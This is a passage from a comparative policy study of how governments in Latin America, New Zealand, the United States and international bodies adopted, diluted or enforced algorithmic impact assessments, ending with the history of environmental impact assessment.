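Peru fits this claim closely. Its lists of banned and high-risk uses are detailed and up to date, and some items match the EU's almost word for word. But the EU requires organisations to send their results to a supervisory authority, while Peruvian ministries keep the analysis on file unless someone with the power to see it asks. Peru also only invites banks and insurers to carry out the assessment, which the EU requires of them. Kahn-Freund's theory predicts this dilution.

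Even so, more of the original model survived in Peru than in Uruguay or Mexico. Peru's decree makes the analysis compulsory for central government, whereas Uruguayan officials can ignore Agesic's guide without breaking a rule. Peru's Comptroller also sits outside the ministries.

Brazil fits the pattern of loss less well, because the Senate text includes an authority, public conclusions and fines, and some of these provisions are stronger than the European ones. The drafters could rely on an existing data protection authority and on penalties that Brazilian companies already knew. Berkowitz and colleagues linked such familiarity to more effective borrowed law.

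Two countries are too few to establish that Peru's version became binding because it had no fines, or that Brazil's is stuck because it has them. The difference may also be procedural, since a decree needs fewer votes than a bill. The Chamber doesn't seem to object to European-style enforcement in general. In early December 2026 it approved a separate bill similar to the EU's Digital Markets Act, despite resistance from American technology companies, as Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026) reported.

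The EU's first bans took effect in February 2025, almost three years before its fundamental rights impact assessment will. If even the EU needs longer to set up inspectors and procedures than to list regulated uses, time and expense may explain part of the gap in Peru, and that part would have appeared even if Peru had borrowed nothing. However, the Peruvian decree does not provide for fines, even at a later date.

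### Whether European rules are a burden or a protection

The spread of EU rules to other countries is known as the Brussels effect. ITIF, an American think tank funded partly by technology companies, calls it "regulatory imperialism" in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. Its main example is data protection. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose laws it considers equivalent to its own, so governments copy European law in the hope of qualifying. ITIF counted only two countries in the Global South that had qualified, Argentina and Uruguay. In its view, many others took on the costs of the European model without gaining the free flow of data.

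This kind of pressure probably explains little about impact assessments. The AI Act has no equivalent approval for whole countries, and a Peruvian ministry doesn't need European permission to sort benefit claims. A simpler reason, according to lawyers cited in the International Bar Association's analysis, is that the EU model suits parts of Latin America's existing legal culture, particularly in data protection and cybersecurity. This fits Watson's account of ordinary legal borrowing.

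ITIF's cost figures don't transfer well either. It cites a study that attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018 to tighter restrictions on data flows. The EU's data protection regulation only began to apply in May 2018, and limits on moving data abroad are very different from a duty to study a system's effects before using it.

The argument about capacity is stronger. The Bar Association's experts warned that European requirements for documentation, testing and incident reporting could strain regulators and small companies. In Brazil, the national lawyers' institute, IAB, described the July 2024 draft as a model of "extreme complexity". Assessments also take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If one cost $20,000 (an invented figure), it would take a tenth of the annual revenue of a start-up earning $200,000, but a negligible share of a multinational's.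 The assessment would protect no one if the regulator had no staff to read it.

Supporters of regulation reply that clear duties can help innovation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian civil society groups, argues in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that regulation opens the way to responsible use and lets AI contribute to welfare, science and productivity in government. Some in industry accept part of this argument. In its study of the bill's effects on companies, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, acknowledged that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty.

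Hardly any agencies in Uruguay or Chile appear to have followed their country's voluntary guidance. Officials with deadlines rarely do optional work, even when it is useful.

The two sides are partly talking about different organisations. The burden falls mainly on companies, especially small ones, and Peru has already dealt with much of it by making impact analysis voluntary for companies and giving them more time to meet the other duties. A binding rule is most needed in government, because someone claiming housing benefit can't go to another ministry instead. Central government also likely has few enough high-risk systems for officials to assess each one.

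Even when a rule is binding, someone has to notice when an office ignores it. Peru could make that easier without hiring engineers by requiring ministries to publish their completed analyses, so that journalists, tenants' groups and opposition politicians could see which were missing. Brazil's Senate text already makes the conclusions public.

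## New Zealand and the United States: what wealthy governments kept and dropped

Peru lets some municipalities opt out of its AI rules because they may lack the resources to follow them. The national governments of New Zealand and the United States employ plenty of statisticians, lawyers and privacy specialists. If governments weaken assessments mainly because they lack resources, these two countries should have kept the parts that others dropped. They did so only partly. New Zealand wrote a detailed assessment but left it optional. The US government made an assessment compulsory for its own agencies, with generous exceptions, and Colorado repealed its requirement for companies before anyone had to complete an assessment.

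### A charter without penalties

Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, launched the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* in July 2020. Government agencies that sign it promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, consult the people affected, manage bias in their data, have algorithms peer reviewed and offer a way to challenge decisions. They also promise to embed a Māori perspective consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs.

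The charter doesn't define an algorithm, on the grounds that a very simple one can do as much harm as a complex one. Instead, agencies rate their algorithms on a matrix, using three levels of likelihood that something will go wrong (improbable, occasional or probable) and three levels of impact, which depend on how many people a decision reaches and how serious the effects are. The combination gives a risk rating. The charter "could" apply at low risk, "should" apply at moderate risk and "must" apply at high risk.

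The impact rating for the housing-benefit software depends largely on how an official judges a six-week wait, and that official works for the office that wants to use the software. One official might call the impact moderate, while another who thinks about eviction might call it high.

The charter uses the word "must", but it is voluntary. It is not legally binding and has no sanctions or formal process for monitoring compliance, according to the terms of reference in Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). This may have made it easier to sign. Twenty-one agencies had signed by the launch, according to GovTech Review's *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter*. The New Zealand Government's web page for the charter now lists 29, including the police, the tax department and the Ministry of Social Development.

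### What the first-year review found

The consulting firm Taylor Fry carried out the review. It interviewed ten outside experts and the 14 agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms, and sent questionnaires to others. Almost everyone supported the charter. It had led several agencies to publish lists of their algorithms, mostly for the first time, and some to choose simpler models that staff could oversee more easily. But few agencies had applied the commitments to any specific algorithm. Most had only listed their algorithms and rated the risks.

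Most agencies found the matrix too simple, and some used their own tools instead. Some worried that it was easy to game because agencies rate themselves. When agencies shared case studies, some thought another agency had underestimated the risk of one of its key algorithms. The missing definition also caused trouble, since some agencies had to work out which of their hundreds of processes the charter covered.

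The review shows that a wealthy government can also lack capacity. Some agencies struggled to find anyone who could measure bias. A small group of experts in Māori data advised many agencies, often without pay. One agency with sophisticated algorithms hadn't signed because it feared it couldn't find the resources to comply, though the reviewers thought it might have overestimated the effort.

The reviewers suggested a public register, an oversight body and possibly non-binding audits. They couldn't recommend a compulsory charter because the terms of reference put its voluntary nature out of scope. The public broadcaster RNZ (2022) reported that there was still no action plan nine months later.

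### The impact assessment toolkit

In December 2023 Stats NZ released its *Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit*, written by the privacy consultant Frith Tweedie. It replaces the charter's matrix with the *Algorithm Threshold Assessment Questionnaire*, whose four screening questions cover operational decisions, policy decisions, AI likely to affect people materially, and sensitive personal information. Answering "yes" or "unsure" to any of them calls for a full assessment. The housing-benefit software would need one on the last question alone, because it uses information about people's finances.

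The full assessment, Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire*, has twelve sections of mostly open questions, with no points or weights. Teams describe the worst case, including the likely headline and who would take the blame. They explain how Māori took part in the algorithm's design and how it will affect them. If the software comes from a supplier, teams explain how its training data suits New Zealand, especially when the supplier won't disclose that data.

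The toolkit handles missing information better than Canada's questionnaire, where teams choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* tells teams to write down what they couldn't answer and why, and to treat the gap as part of the risk. A ministry that buys closed foreign software would do better to copy New Zealand's rule than Canada's.

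Ratings return in the final step, when the agency uses the template in Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment report* (2023) to rate the likelihood and impact of each harm on a five-by-five grid, before and after safeguards. The template gives "Difficulty accessing services" as an example of moderate impact. If the slow queue is almost certain to cause that, the risk is high, and the agency shouldn't accept it without safeguards and a formal decision. The agency can therefore use the form to identify a harmful delay, which Canada's duty to explain refusals and the EU's list of high-risk uses may both fail to cover.

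The grid is much less convincing for unlikely harms. It classes any harm with less than a 20% chance of happening in a year as "rare", and it rates rare harms as low risk even when the impact is severe, which includes death. The template allows agencies to accept low risks, so an agency that followed it literally could accept a 15% yearly chance of someone dying. Stats NZ presumably didn't intend this, and it tells agencies to adapt the ratings, but a government that copied the grid unchanged would also copy the problem.

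The agency's managers approve or reject the report and do not have to show it to anyone outside the agency. Agencies can also choose how much of the toolkit to adopt.

The 2021 reviewers thought Canada's assessment could serve as a template, and the toolkit's user guide includes it in a long list of references. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute's assessment for British health care, Microsoft's template, the EU's proposed AI Act, and frameworks from the US standards agency NIST and the US Government Accountability Office. It doesn't identify which questions came from which source. New Zealand left out Canada's points, its levels and the duties attached to them, so it seems to have borrowed the idea without copying the instrument.

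The 2020 charter looks closer to independent invention than to copying. Nearly all the foundations it lists are from New Zealand, and there was little to copy at the time. *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, by the New Zealand law firm Buddle Findlay, describes France as the only country then identified as having legislated for algorithmic transparency.

### What New Zealand agencies have done with it

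More than two years after the toolkit came out, no agency had published a completed assessment. *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) connects this to the lack of enforcement. Some agencies may have completed assessments privately, since the toolkit is for internal use. But *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* (Bocacao) reports that agencies introducing AI tools have carried out only privacy assessments. A search of signatories' websites in December 2025 found only one agency-wide list of algorithms, at the Ministry of Justice.

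Work on oversight has been slow. The agency left oversight and governance to a third phase of work when it released the toolkit, according to Stats NZ's *Is this algorithm harmful?*. The government has committed to a central AI register by 2027, but Bocacao found no public sign that it had considered an oversight body for the charter.

Bocacao and colleagues don't think New Zealand needs a new law for government AI, because existing law constrains agencies. Under the Official Information Act 1982, people can ask for the rules behind decisions that may affect them and the reasons for decisions about themselves. An approximate explanation constructed afterwards isn't enough. A claimant in the slow queue could probably use the Act if the sorting counts as a decision or recommendation. As in Uruguay and Chile, an older information law may help more than the newer document. But the claimant would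 get the reasons only after the sorting, and reasons for one case wouldn't show whether the software delays people with irregular earnings more often than others.

### US federal agencies: a duty with exceptions

US federal agencies have less choice. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, published *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known for short as M-24-10. This memorandum set minimum practices, including an impact assessment, for AI that affects people's rights or safety. According to *Federal AI Use Cases Double in 2024, New Report Shows*, agencies that couldn't meet the standards had to stop using the AI by December 1, 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

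The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which aimed to speed up federal use of AI but kept the impact assessment. It merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact AI". Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government's Use of AI* describes this as AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit, jobs and other programmes. The housing-benefit software might qualify because it sends some claims straight to payment. But an agency could argue that its staff decide all the difficult claims, so the output isn't the basis for any refusal.

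According to FairNow, a company that sells AI compliance software, the assessment covers the system's purpose, data quality, potential impacts and costs, and includes an independent review and a schedule for reassessment. Agencies must also test high-impact AI before launch, monitor it, train the staff who use it, and offer remedies or appeals to people affected by its decisions.

According to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact system isn't performing properly, OMB requires the agency to have a plan for suspending it until it complies. If the agency can't adequately reduce the risks, it has to stop using the system. New Zealand's toolkit has no requirement as strong.

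But the exceptions are wide. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* says that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. The officer can also exempt small, short pilots under certain conditions. Agencies have to publish their waivers and report them to OMB, and Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that they must justify them. This makes abuse easier to spot, but the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it. For example, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the federal personnel office, says that an agency using high-impact AI in hiring can either follow the minimum practices or ask its own chief AI officer for a waiver.

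There is no good evidence that either memorandum was derived from Canada's directive. Both cite only American laws and executive orders as their basis. Federal agencies had also been assessing environmental impacts for half a century, so they didn't need to learn the method from Canada. American officials may well have read the Canadian questionnaire, but independent invention is at least as plausible as borrowing.

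### How often agencies used the exceptions

In 2024, 37 agencies reported 1,757 uses of AI, of which 227 affected rights or safety. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reports that 206 of the 227 received extensions of up to a year, so about nine in ten of the systems that most needed the safeguards could keep running before all the safeguards were in place. The impact assessment was among the practices that agencies most often asked to postpone.

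Agencies with extensions may still have done some of the work, because an extension might cover only one missing practice. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 145 of the 227 systems, so it alone could have a large effect on the figures. Agencies had about eight months between the memorandum and the deadline, which may not have been enough to test and assess older systems. M-25-21 then set its own deadline of April 2026, 16 months after the original one.

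The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this a 105% increase on the 1,757 reported for 2024, but ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a 2024 total of roughly 2,133, which would make the increase about 69%.

It is harder to find out what happened to the safeguards. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies to provide information about waivers, but no government-wide count of completed assessments, waivers or extensions for 2025 seems to be public. Agencies also differ substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses, according to FedScoop, so any total would be hard to compare with the 227 from the year before. The public record doesn't establish whether the 206 systems with extensions were ever assessed, or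 whether any agency switched one off.

### Colorado's duty, repealed before it began

The federal memoranda don't cover how private companies use AI. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law covering companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI. It would have required companies using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and publish a summary. The EU also uses the term "high-risk", but that alone doesn't show that Colorado copied the EU's law.

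Colorado first postponed the start of its 2024 AI act from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 act will never take effect. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the impact assessments, risk programmes and duty of care among the parts removed.

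The new law starts on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it. It covers technology that uses personal data and materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or education. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the remaining duties of companies that use it:

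- They must disclose the technology and explain its decisions.
- People can correct their data and ask for a human review.
- Companies must keep records for three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. People can still sue under existing discrimination law. The new law is broader than the old one in one respect, as it drops exemptions for some federally regulated companies.

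Suppose a landlord in Denver uses software to rank people who apply for a flat. If the software wrongly marks an applicant as a bad payer, they should be able to learn of the error, correct it and ask for a person to review the decision. But the landlord doesn't have to check beforehand whether the software ranks people with irregular earnings lower, and each applicant sees only their own result. The attorney general might find the pattern later in the landlord's records, after those people have had to look for somewhere else to live.

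Politics explains this repeal better than a shortage of skills does. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about costs, and warnings from many in the technology industry that companies would avoid the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own. LawFuel reports that the replacement passed 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Some small companies might have struggled to write an assessment, but legislators could have given them more time or made the duty optional for them, as Peru did.

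### Capacity or political choice?

| | New Zealand agencies | US federal agencies | Companies in Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Optional | Compulsory for high-impact AI unless waived | None |
| Publication | No duty to publish assessments | Yearly inventory, plus waivers | Disclosure to people affected |
| Who checks | The agency itself | The agency, which reports to OMB | Attorney general |
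| Consequence of non-compliance | None | Duty to stop using the AI | Up to $20,000 per violation |

Capacity seems to have helped governments preserve the written tools and count their systems. New Zealand could commission a questionnaire that fits its own laws and its obligations to Māori, while Uruguay's guide still contains a question that a translator apparently misunderstood. The US government collected inventories from 56 agencies, whereas most of the Uruguayan bodies in Agesic's survey didn't reply.

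New Zealand is wealthy but still dropped the publication of assessments, even though publishing a finished document takes hardly any technical skill. Bocacao points out that New Zealand's open data site runs on the same software as the Canadian portal where departments post their assessments. New Zealand could add a tag for assessments and tell agencies to use it, but so far it has chosen not to.

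Bias testing and independent review are harder to classify. They need specialists who are scarce even in wealthy countries, which may explain some of the American extensions. But a government short of specialists makes a political choice when it decides whether to train more, allow more time or make the work optional.

Capacity also can't explain why US agencies must stop using non-compliant AI while New Zealand's don't have to. The US requirement survived a change of president. Part of the reason may be that OMB already had power over agencies through their budgets, as Canada's Treasury Board does, while Stats NZ had no formal role in checking whether signatories kept their promises. This fits Kahn-Freund's argument that whether a law can be transplanted depends partly on how a country distributes power. To give the charter similar force, New Zealand would have to let some institution overrule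 its ministries, which it can't do by hiring more data scientists.

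## UNESCO and the Council of Europe: assessments designed for use in many countries

Canada wrote its questionnaire for its own departments, and Uruguay's version left out the scores and the duties. Two international organisations have instead written assessments for many countries to adopt. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, followed with a method called HUDERIA in 2024. Both organisations planned for local adaptation, so we can use their assessments to test whether such planning keeps an assessment intact.

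### UNESCO's two tools

Impact assessment is the first policy area in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the agency's 193 member states adopted. UNESCO then developed two tools to help governments follow it. Governments use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to examine whether their laws, policies and institutions can deal with the risks of AI, and the Ethical Impact Assessment to examine a single AI system. A country can complete a readiness assessment without examining any AI system, so the number of completed readiness assessments does not indicate how many systems governments have assessed.

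UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) begins with scoping questions. Suppose the housing-benefit office is buying a machine-learning version of its software. The office describes the system and explains why it prefers AI to other options, such as hiring more staff. It confirms that it won't use the software for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out. It then names the person with final authority over the project and plans how to consult the people affected.

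The rest of the form covers seven topics: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness of AI. Under each topic, the office answers questions about safeguards and then lists possible benefits and harms. It uses four-point scales to grade each harm for gravity, likelihood and how easily people could recover, and describes who would suffer and for how long.

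Assessors can disagree about which grade a harm should get. UNESCO gives "extra costs" as an example of harm that people can overcome with some difficulty, and "economic loss" as an example of harm that causes serious difficulties and has lasting effects. A late fee on the rent is both an extra cost and an economic loss, so it could get either grade. UNESCO also gives no formula for combining the grades and sets no score at which heavier duties begin.

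UNESCO wrote the form mainly for officials who buy AI, and acknowledges that they may not know enough to complete it. In one of its examples, a team that doesn't own the data and doesn't yet know what the system will look like answers only the early questions. It can send most of the others to companies bidding for the contract and consider their answers when choosing a winner. This is practical, but it gives bidders a reason to describe their products favourably, and an office with little technical capacity would struggle to check their answers. Chile's experience also suggests that a form tied to tenders would miss many systems, although UNESCO says officials can use it outside procurement.

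In an early flyer, UNESCO promised impact assessments of "universal relevance", but the 2023 document describes the form as "not a universal tool" and leaves each country to adapt it to its own rules. UNESCO encourages governments to publish completed assessments but doesn't require it, so even a full search of government websites could miss some.

### How HUDERIA works

HUDERIA is a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements, which public bodies and companies can use.

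The first is a context-based risk analysis. The benefits office describes the software, lists circumstances that make harm more likely, such as poor data on irregular earnings, and identifies the people it could affect. The office can end the assessment there if serious harm looks unlikely, or abandon the software if the risks outweigh the benefits. Otherwise it may go on to stakeholder engagement, where it works out whose views are missing and consults those people.

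In the risk and impact assessment, the office studies how each harm could happen and how bad it would be. It then writes a mitigation plan, which should first avoid harm where possible, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, compensate them. For the slow queue, these steps might mean leaving urgent rent claims out of the sorting, having staff check the queue every week, backdating late payments and covering late fees.

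The office judges each harm on four variables. *Scale* is how serious the harm is. *Scope* covers how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. *Reversibility* is how far people can return to their earlier situation, and *probability* is how likely the harm is. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity.

The questions on scope also cover exposure, meaning the share of a group that suffers the harm. The Council of Europe's example is people on low incomes who depend on a model that allocates public benefits. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 housing-benefit claimants have irregular earnings, and the software sends 600 of them to the slow queue along with 900 of the other 9,000. An office that counted only the people in the queue would see that most have steady wages, but would miss that exposure is 60% among claimants with irregular earnings and 10% among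 the rest.

### What the Council of Europe dropped before anyone adopted it

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drafted the original proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022). Its first questionnaire would automatically generate a list of actions for the team to take. The proposal also included a "Risk Index Number" and an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the team has met its goals.

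The adopted guidance has neither the automatic list nor the assurance case. National authorities or project teams decide whether to combine the four variables into a score and where to set any threshold. They can reorder the elements or use only some of them, and consulting the people affected is optional.

The Council of Europe also became more cautious about HUDERIA's purpose. It had always planned a non-binding method, but *Introducing the HUDERIA* (Pak, 2024) quoted a mandate "to support the implementation" of the Council's treaty on AI. According to the 2026 publication, HUDERIA has a "facilitative role" but is not a means of implementing the treaty, and its detailed resources are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice.

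Kahn-Freund's theory predicts this dilution, but here it happened in Strasbourg, before there was an assessment for countries to borrow. The published guidance doesn't explain the changes. Some may have been made for practical reasons, since an automatic list of duties would have to fit every country's law.

| Part of the assessment | UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Voluntary; mainly for AI that governments buy | Voluntary; for public or private AI |
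| Risk categories | Seven topics, including the environment | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Grades | Four each for gravity, recovery and likelihood | Users choose the method |
| Threshold for heavier duties | None | States or project teams decide |
| Publication | Encouraged | Suggested |
| Outside review | Questions about audits, but no duty | Outside experts suggested |
| Sanctions | None | None |

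### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe adopted the binding text, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024. Chapter V requires parties to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025). Parties therefore need some way of assessing AI, but they don't have to use HUDERIA.

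Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Canada, the United States, Uruguay and the EU have also signed. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, does not list Mexico, Chile, Brazil, Peru or New Zealand. On October 23, 2026, it showed only one ratification, by the EU on May 15.

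The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. Four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them members. If all four ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on April 1, 2027.

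Even then, the treaty's duties would differ from country to country. A party can apply the obligations directly to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks companies create. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the obligations to companies through its AI Act, so ratifying the treaty has not brought forward the Act's postponed duties for high-risk AI. Uruguay might argue that its data protection assessments already satisfy part of Chapter V.

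### Ukraine's trial of HUDERIA

Ukraine has the best-documented trial of HUDERIA. Its digital ministry and the law firm Juscutum opened the project with a webinar in September 2024, with British and American funding, according to Juscutum's *Responsible AI* (2024). Each participating company had a mentor with legal expertise to help it through the assessment. The companies' products included a video analytics platform, assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a career-planning tool, a fitness app and software that fills in doctors' reports.

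Leslie and Klymchuk report in *From Treaty to Practice* that participants wanted basic training in human rights, which the team provided. Participants also wanted a tool for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups.

The request for examples shows a drawback of flexibility. The Council of Europe had left teams to decide how to grade harm, and the teams asked for more help doing so. By April 2026 it had published long lists of risk factors with examples, but it had not yet written the detailed resources on stakeholder engagement.

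Leslie and Klymchuk conclude that the method can lead to better products. Neither is independent, since Leslie co-wrote the original proposal and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. They don't describe the risks found in any product or give an example of a company changing its design, and the companies' completed assessments don't appear to be public. The trial is therefore better evidence that companies can use HUDERIA with a mentor's help than that it prevents harm.

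Trials of other human rights assessments for AI have produced somewhat more specific findings. The United Nations Development Programme's *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* reports that projects in Croatia and Spain uncovered risks of discrimination, exclusion and excessive surveillance, some of them in credit scoring and the targeting of social protection.

In August 2025 Ukraine's digital ministry added HUDERIA to the services in its sandbox, where companies test AI with official support. The Council of Europe is also running a project with Ukraine and Moldova, the *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups*, which will produce simplified forms, templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with assessments. The project has no reported results yet. The Council of Europe has also opened a HUDERIA Academy to train officials and companies, which should help with the shortage of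 mentors.

### The price of fitting every legal system

There are good reasons not to set the same thresholds for every country, including differences in population. In the Council of Europe's examples, a system with about 10,000 applicants a year affects a moderate number of people, and one with 1.2 million policyholders affects a large number. San Marino, which has signed the treaty, has around 34,000 people. A benefits system covering all of them would be closer to the moderate example, even though a failure could affect everyone in the country.

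But if each state sets its own threshold, the same software can require a full assessment in one country and not in another. Suppose two countries rate the benefits software from 1 to 4 on each of HUDERIA's variables, and both give it 2 for scale, 2 for scope, 2 for reversibility and 4 for probability. The first country requires a full assessment if the average rating is at least 3, so the software, which averages 2.5, doesn't need one. The second requires a full assessment if any rating is 4, so its benefits office has to do one, although both countries could accurately report that they use HUDERIA.

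Sanctions are even harder to write for many countries at once. A fine needs an authority with the power to impose it, and a right to sue needs a court that will hear the case. An international body can recommend both, but it can't give a country's benefits regulator the power to stop a launch. Designing an assessment for many countries can prevent some of the losses seen in Uruguay, such as a question that makes no sense in translation or a form with no space for the responsible official, but it can't supply the legal powers needed to enforce it.

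### Should a country be ready before it imposes duties?

UNESCO presents the readiness assessment as a first step towards building a government's capacity, and there is a good case for starting there. An office without lawyers, statisticians or privacy staff can't answer most questions about a complex system. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's warning about overloading weak organisations also supports this approach. A government that knows what it lacks can also ask donors for the right help.

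Ukraine has a readiness assessment under way, described in PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*, and has planned its AI rules in a similar order. The Ukrainian Bar Association's *UkrAIne* sets out a first stage that uses HUDERIA, a sandbox, guides and voluntary codes to prepare companies and a future regulator. In the second stage, Ukraine would implement a law like the EU's AI Act. Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* reports that a group of more than 100 officials, legislators and experts has discussed the future law and regulator, which suggests that the second stage will follow.

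One objection to starting with a readiness assessment is that governments keep using AI while they prepare. In May 2026, more than a year and a half after the HUDERIA trial began, Osmak (2026), in *Модель HUDERIA як основа формування політики управління ризиками штучного інтелекту в Україні*, found that Ukraine's public administration still had no institutionalised way of assessing AI risks. A readiness assessment also doesn't oblige a government to take the next step, and the ministries that would have to carry out impact assessments may delay declaring themselves ready.

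Some duties need much less preparation than others. Testing for bias takes specialists and suitable data, so a government may reasonably train people first. Listing the systems in use, naming an official responsible for each and publishing any existing assessments are mostly clerical tasks, which a government could require while it finds out what else it needs.

HUDERIA is also useful to an individual office. Before building or buying a system, the team considers whether it has enough people and resources to control the risks. If the benefits office lacks them, it can postpone the software until it has them, and keep paying claims the old way.

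## Environmental impact assessment: the longer record of an earlier transplant

Even Canada's compulsory AIA has been in force for less than eight years, so it is too early to know whether weak copies will get stronger or fade away. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) has a much longer record, beginning with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview by ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, describes NEPA as the first federal statute to use impact statements. In October 1977, when NEPA was about as old as Canada's directive is now, France issued the decree that put its own version into effect. Nearly every country has since adopted EIA.

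### How the original works

The U.S. Code requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Approving someone else's project can count as an action, so a private project that needs a federal permit may also require a statement. For example, before the Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway in north-eastern Utah, it prepared a statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025).

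The statement covers the project's effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, and any resources the project would permanently use up. An agency that isn't sure whether the effects are significant can do a shorter assessment first. It may then skip the full statement if changes to the project would reduce the harm enough. Agencies have traditionally published a draft, invited comments from the public and other agencies, and answered them in the final version. The agency can still approve the most harmful option, as long as it has studied and disclosed the harm.

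Agencies take this duty seriously because courts enforce it. Yang, a law professor at Santa Clara University who surveyed the world's EIA laws in 2019, writes that people can sue over a missing or inadequate statement and halt the project until the agency fixes the problem. A developer with loans to repay loses money every month the project is delayed, so the agency has good reason to do the paperwork properly.

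But NEPA doesn't mention lawsuits. American judges allowed them under general administrative law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes these lawsuits, notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenger, and blames certain lower courts for turning a procedural duty into a weapon against infrastructure. In May 2025, the Supreme Court sided with the Utah railway 8 to 0. The law firm Perkins Coie reports in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* that the Court called the act "purely procedural" and said that courts need not always suspend a project's approval because its statement is flawed. It also noted that Congress may never have meant courts to review the statements.

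Judges therefore created the strongest enforcement mechanism in the American system, and they can also weaken it. A country that translated NEPA word for word would have received the rule for when an impact statement is required and the requirement to write one, but not the enforcement that American judges added.

### How it spread

Some governments copied EIA to catch up with legal systems they considered more advanced, and aid agencies helped them with training and drafting. (Yang once ran an American-funded programme of this kind, so the account is first-hand but not neutral.) The World Bank and other development banks require an assessment for the projects they finance, whatever the borrower's law requires. The European Community made EIA compulsory for its members in 1985. Two years later the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted 13 principles to help countries introduce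 it, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment recounts. In 1992 the Rio Declaration called on all states to use it.

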